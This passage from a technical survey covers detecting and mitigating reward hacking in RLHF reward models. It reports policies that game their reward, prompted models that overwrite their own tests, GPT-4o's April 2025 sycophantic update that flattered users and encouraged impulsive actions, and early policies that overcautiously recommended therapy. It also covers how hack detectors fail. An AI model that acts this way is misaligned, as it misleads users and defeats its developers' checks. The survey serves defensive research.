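For open-ended tasks, an outside benchmark can serve a similar purpose. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a run in which the reward model's score kept rising while the policy's score on the separate MindEval benchmark rose and then fell. The choice of benchmark matters, however. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies that had learned to exploit their reward did worse on tasks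 like those used in training, but some declined little on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark.

### Language models that read transcripts

A language model can also read the policy's responses and look for cheating. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, brought together eleven public datasets of such behaviour. They tested six language models on 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets, asking each model for the probability that the transcript showed reward hacking. AUROC over all the transcripts ranged from 0.817 to 0.962. (One model was withdrawn before it had read every transcript.)

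| Model | AUROC | Clean transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% |

About half of the transcripts showed hacking, which is probably far more than in an ordinary training run. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that it caught about 89% of the hacks. If it read 10,000 responses and 1% were hacks, it would flag about 89 hacks and 218 clean responses, so most of its flags would be wrong. But if the share of hacks rose to 10%, the share of responses it flagged would rise from 3% to 11%. The flag rate can therefore reveal that a policy is hacking more often, even when individual flags are unreliable.

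The four strongest models tested on all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of multi-turn tool use than on the other four. The share of hacks they caught was also 25 to 28 percentage points lower. GPT-5 Nano, however, was more accurate on the tool-use datasets. The transcripts in these two datasets also differed from the rest in length, subject and labelling, so tool use itself may not be the cause of the differences in accuracy.

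Fine-tuning the reader helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Quan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five of the six datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset it fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

The test is a weak guide to how well readers would detect errors in a preference reward model, for two reasons. Most of the hacks came from models that researchers had prompted to cheat, so they may be easier to spot than hacks a policy discovers in training. The transcripts also contained no *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, which appeared only in a separate multiple-choice part of the benchmark. A reader who can recognise a program that overwrites its own tests may still be unable to tell when praise is excessive.

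### KL divergence, length and style counts

Developers can calculate some warning signs for every response with little extra computation. One is the KL divergence from the reference model, which many training programs already record. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of this divergence for much of training. They explained that if the policy changes by a small amount δ, the expected reward changes in proportion to δ, but the KL divergence grows with δ² because it has its minimum of zero at the starting point. The total gain in reward should therefore double when the divergence rises from 4 to 16 nats.

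A run that departs from this pattern is worth investigating. But the pattern concerns the reward model's score, so a run can follow it while quality falls. KL divergence also rises when the policy switches to different but equally good wording, so it often causes false alarms.

Response length is an obvious thing to monitor because *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) lists padding among the most common forms of reward hacking. Many evaluations now correct for length, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

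Longer answers are sometimes better. In the experiment from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, training with the decision judge raised average length from 837 to 1,056 tokens, enough to trigger a simple length alarm. But training on the answer key, where length alone can't raise the score, increased it to 1,049 because the policy learned to reason at greater length. With a random reward, the average was 863, so training alone doesn't explain the increase.

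*Style counts* measure how often responses contain features such as headings, bulleted lists, apologies, compliments and repeated opening phrases. They would have revealed a problem in some of Bai and colleagues' early policies, which gave the same exaggerated responses to almost any sensitive question. For example, these policies often recommended therapy when a user expressed even mild displeasure. The team concluded that it had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

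A style count can rise for harmless reasons, such as a new batch of prompts asking for lists. Running the reference model on the same prompts shows how much of the rise comes from the prompts. Counts also miss features nobody thought to include. Fein and colleagues measured style more broadly, by how probable a response was under one language model compared with others. They correlated this measure with reward to see whether reward models favour the style of particular models.

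These alarms are easy to run but unreliable, so it makes sense to use them to decide when to collect human labels. A developer who sees a sudden rise in response length or compliments could pause training and have people label several hundred pairs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's short account *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week.

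A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trained its models with a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

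This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the new signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI didn't say whether a learned reward model had turned the ratings into scores, so the episode isn't a clear example of reward model failure. It does show that a deployed model can get worse while most of its developer's checks look good.

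| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The A/B test was not independent of the new reward, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in the test. Anthropic's split-data test also shared an error with its training signal.

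The expert testers were the more independent check. They hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Several testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

After two days of monitoring the release, OpenAI could clearly see the problem. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even if testers' judgment is the only evidence and the A/B results look good.

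## What restores accuracy after the policy has moved?

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on their choices. For Meta's social chatbots, this raised accuracy on the newest comparisons from about 62% to 74%. Collecting new labels takes time and money, so researchers have also tried reweighting old comparisons, updating the reward model from its own scores, and scoring responses more cautiously. Several of these methods produced better policies, though mostly as rated by AI judges. None of them adds information about which of two new responses people prefer.

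### New labels on current responses

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 generations of a Meta language model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators picked the more engaging of two responses. Meta retrained its reward models on the growing collection of choices, then used the retrained reward models to train the next policy.

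The table gives the accuracy of four successive reward models, each trained on every batch of comparisons up to the date in the first column. In these batches, annotators judged responses in existing conversations.

| Newest training batch (2024) | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
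| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Each reward model scored at least 72% on the newest batch in its training data but only 56% to 62% on the next one, which came 25 to 41 days later. Retraining closed the gap every time. Accuracy was lower when annotators themselves chatted with the characters, at 50% to 55% on the next batch and 63% to 67% after retraining. Accuracy on older batches held steady, probably because Meta kept the old comparisons in the training data.

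Changes in the policy may explain only part of these drops. The product and the annotators' questions also changed over time, and some of the responses came from other models or were rewrites produced by prompting. The table is good evidence that retraining works in a real product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation.

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated relabelling effective but expensive and slow. If a comparison takes two minutes, 10,000 of them take about 330 hours. One of Meta's experiments suggests that a single label per training pair is enough, which would save some of this work. Three annotators labelled each pair. The researchers trained one reward model only on pairs with unanimous labels, and another on all pairs, using one randomly chosen label for each. On unanimous test pairs, the first scored 70.9% and the second 71.0%.

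Extra labels were more useful on test pairs. On test pairs with one random label, the trained reward models and a baseline that hadn't trained on this data all scored 59% to 60%. On pairs where all the labelers agreed, the baseline scored 66.8% and the trained models scored about four points higher. A developer who tests only on single labels could therefore miss a real improvement.

Wolf and colleagues compared ways of using the new data in their four-round simulation, where a gold model labelled comparisons on 1,000 prompts per round. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest ones. A sample drawn from all rounds, but no larger than the newest round's data, did only slightly better than the newest data alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from having more data.

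The policy's starting point also mattered. Resetting the policy to the reference model before each round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy instead, the policy overoptimised in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Even if better labels fix the reward model, a policy that has already exploited the old one may not recover.

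A policy can also exploit a freshly trained reward model before the next round of labels. In version 12 of Meta's model, the rate at which the reward model preferred the new policy to the old one rose to 70.7% on user conversations but fell to 43.7% on internal ones. In a test with real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. Meta then chose to keep this preference rate below 65%, and versions 13 to 15 improved engagement again. That limit is based on one clear failure, and engagement isn't the same as quality, so other developers would need to find their own limits.

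### Reweighting old comparisons

As the policy changes, it becomes more likely to write some of the old responses and less likely to write others. Ackermann and colleagues used this to retrain the reward model without new labels. They multiplied the loss on each old pair by an *importance weight*:

w = π(y₊ | x) · π(y₋ | x) / (π₀(y₊ | x) · π₀(y₋ | x))

If the current policy π is three times as likely as the reference model π₀ to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. With unlimited data, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy, which addresses the inconsistency described earlier.

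The weights can become extreme because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If the policy is 10% more likely to write each token in two 50-token responses, the pair's weight is about 13,800. With limited data, a few such pairs can dominate training. If one pair in a set of 1,000 has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, the set is about as informative as four equally weighted pairs, by the usual formula for effective sample size.

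Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 13,800 into 1.01. They also changed the denominator to cap the ratio at 10 before taking the power, so no weight could exceed 1.0023. A pair that the new policy was 5 × 10²¹ times less likely to write still had a weight of about 0.95.

The full method trains the policy in stages and retrains the reward model between them. The group used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model to label the training pairs and judge the results. The table gives win rates against reference responses.

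| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row is an average over three random seeds, and the other rows use one seed each. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the Skywork model as both labeller and judge, the Pythia 1B win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The three-stage method took 19% longer than ordinary training. The gains are large for little extra compute, at least on summaries, but no human judges confirmed them.

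### How much does the reweighting contribute?

The weights may have contributed little to these gains. At the start of each new stage, Ackermann and colleagues also made the KL penalty measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the original reference model, and they reset the network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward. They tested these two changes separately on Pythia 1B, with one seed per run.

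| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with the reset | 60.0 |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 7.9 of the two-stage method's 9.0 points. The remaining 1.1 points could easily be chance, because the two-stage method's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across seeds in the main experiment. The three-stage method did 4.2 points better than the new KL reference alone, but the paper doesn't say how long that run trained, so the comparison may not be fair.

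Even a real difference might come from retraining itself rather than from the weights. A retrained reward model has somewhat different random errors from the old one, so some of the flaws the policy had begun to exploit may disappear. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would separate this effect from the reweighting, but the group didn't report one.

A test of larger powers also gives little support to the weights. Without the cap, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03, the weights can differ severalfold between pairs, yet the result was no better than with nearly equal weights. (The group describes 0.001 as roughly averaging the ratio over tokens, but for two 106-token responses the matching power would be about 0.005.)

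Reweighting improved the reward model in the group's two-dimensional example, where they used unflattened weights. In the language-model experiments, the effect of reweighting alone is unmeasured and probably small. The larger gain came from letting the policy move further, which suggests that the original reward model was still useful beyond the point where the KL penalty had held the policy. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

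Even full-strength weights would not help if the new policy writes responses unlike anything in the old data, because there would be no relevant pairs to weight more heavily. The method also requires the probability of each old response under the model that wrote it, which developers may not have for public preference data.

### Updating the reward model from its own scores

Another way to avoid human labeling is to generate preference labels automatically. Ackermann and colleagues implemented an earlier method of this kind for comparison. It samples ten responses to each prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and treats a response from the largest group as preferred. On summaries with Pythia 1B, the resulting policies won 57.1% of comparisons on average, less than the 62.9% for ordinary PPO, and the result varied widely between seeds.

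Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead took labels from the reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. For each prompt, the policy writes four or eight responses. The method labels the response with the highest reward score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. After every policy update, it trains the reward head on these pairs and keeps the backbone frozen.

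The reward model's own labels can't directly correct a wrong ranking. Suppose a bad response scores 3 and a good one scores 1. Under the Bradley–Terry loss given earlier, a correct label would push the scores together with a gradient of magnitude 0.88, while the reward model's own label pushes them further apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.12.

The method does have another source of information, which is the policy's hidden vectors. A small attention module, trained together with the head, combines the policy's last-layer vectors for all the tokens into one vector, h′. The head then scores a mixture of h′ and the reward model's usual vector h:

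ωh + (1 − ω)h′

The weight ω starts near 1 and falls to 0.6 or 0.7 during training, so the policy's vectors gradually gain influence. The loss also includes a term that favours groups in which one response stands out from the rest. Huang and colleagues intended this term to widen the gaps between scores, but it uses standardised scores, so widening every gap by the same factor doesn't change the term.

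The table compares several versions of the method, all using the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. The dialogue column gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Reward model during policy training | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Head updated, no policy vectors | 31.0 | 66.9 |
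| Policy vectors added, nothing updated | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| Policy vectors added, head and attention updated | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Updating the head alone helped slightly on dialogue but lowered the summary win rate by more than eight points. The paper describes this version as better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which is true only for dialogue. The full method improved both dialogue and summaries. Replacing the policy's vectors with random noise lowered the dialogue win rate to 25.4%, so the vectors seem to contain useful information. This fits the earlier finding that a small head can extract a good deal of information about the quality of a language model's answers from the model's own hidden vectors.

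The updated reward model's accuracy on 1,024 test pairs from UltraFeedback also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. These pairs came from the dataset rather than the current policy, so they don't measure on-policy accuracy. The evidence is promising, but it doesn't show that the method corrects the errors a policy is exploiting.

### Training for larger score differences

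During PPO, a reward model may begin to give nearly equal scores to all of the policy's responses to a prompt. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes MetaRM to restore the differences between the scores. MetaRM uses the original human comparisons and unlabelled responses from the current policy.

For each prompt, the policy writes k responses (five in the experiments). The following quantity measures how far apart their scores are:

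J = (2/k²) · Σ σ(|rᵢ − rⱼ|), summed over every pair of responses

Two equal scores contribute σ(0), or 0.5, to the sum, and a gap of three points contributes 0.95. Each training step first makes a temporary change to the reward model's parameters θ that increases J:

θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ)

The method then calculates the gradient of the usual preference loss L at θ′, using the original human comparisons, and applies it to the parameters before the temporary change:

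θ ← θ − α∇L(θ′)

Here η and α are step sizes. When η is small, the preference loss at θ′ is approximately L + η∇L·∇J. Lowering the second term favours parameters for which improving the fit to the human comparisons also separates the new responses.

J depends only on the size of each score gap, so if the reward model overrates a flattering answer, widening that answer's lead over an honest one raises J just as much as widening a correct gap would. Only the original comparisons show which response should score higher, and they may not cover the new kind of response.

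Small gaps between scores aren't always a fault in the reward model. The group also found that responses become much less varied after PPO, so even a perfect reward model might give them more similar scores.

Unlike the previous two methods, MetaRM has been tested with human judges. Dou and colleagues ran several rounds of reinforcement learning with Llama 2 7B and adapted the reward model before each round. People then compared the policy's responses to 100 prompts with those of the supervised fine-tuned model. The table gives wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

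| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 wins, 20 losses | 44 wins, 17 losses | 54 wins, 30 losses |
| 2 | 63 wins, 9 losses | 65 wins, 8 losses | 57 wins, 31 losses |
| 3 | 72 wins, 6 losses | 69 wins, 2 losses | 63 wins, 22 losses |
| 4 | 68 wins, 5 losses | 65 wins, 12 losses | 77 wins, 16 losses |
| 5 | Not reported | Not reported | 69 wins, 19 losses |

Wins rose for three or four rounds and then fell. With 100 prompts, each fall could be due to chance, but wins as judged by GPT-4 fell in the same rounds on all three tasks. The method therefore seems to delay the need for new labels rather than remove it.

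People also preferred the policy from MetaRM's best round to one trained with ordinary PPO, by 67 wins to 5 on helpfulness and 54 to 27 on summaries. Choosing the best of several rounds favours MetaRM, and a fairer test would give ordinary PPO the same number of rounds. MetaRM didn't reduce accuracy on the original validation pairs, but the group didn't measure accuracy on new pairs with human labels.

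### Cautious scoring with several reward models

Developers can also leave the reward models' errors in place and make them harder to exploit. Coste and colleagues proposed training several reward models and giving each response a conservative combination of their scores, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. One option is to use the lowest score. Another is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean:

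R = mean(r₁, …, rₖ) − λ · variance(r₁, …, rₖ)

Suppose three reward models score one response 3, 3 and 3, and another 6, 4 and −1. Both responses average 3, but their minimums are 3 and −1. With λ = 0.1, the second formula gives them 3 and about 2.1. Either rule makes the policy less likely to produce responses that only some of the reward models rate highly.

Neither rule helps with the shared errors described earlier, which Eisenstein and colleagues found even among separately pretrained reward models. They concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

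Wolf and colleagues tested ensembles again in their 2025 repeated-labelling experiment. They combined the reward models from successive rounds, each trained on a different policy's responses, rather than several models trained on the same data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores did no better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking either the average or the minimum score did much better, and by the fourth round both methods came close to matching a single reward model trained on all the comparisons.

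The later test doesn't show that caution can replace new labels, because every round included new labels. The reward models were also tiny by current standards, and a gold model supplied all the labels. Every member of an ensemble must score each response during policy training, whereas pooling the comparisons requires only one reward model. The researchers also averaged the reward models' parameters into a single model, which avoids the extra scoring and worked about as well as averaging the scores.

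### What each method needs and leaves unsolved

A developer could combine these methods by using a label-free repair to extend the time between labelling rounds, then checking the repair against human choices at the next round.

| Method | What it needs | Source of preference information | Failure it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | Annotators and repeated reward model training | People comparing recent responses | Labellers' shared mistakes, and exploitation between rounds |
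| Reweighting | Old pairs and their probabilities under both policies | Old comparisons | New kinds of response that the old pairs don't cover |
| Head updates with policy vectors | Access to the policy's hidden vectors during training | The reward model's own rankings | Confident wrong rankings, which the labels may reinforce |
| MetaRM | Old pairs and unlabelled new responses | Old comparisons | New responses that the reward model separates in the wrong order |
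| Cautious ensemble | Several reward models scoring every response | The comparisons used to train its members | Errors that all the members share |
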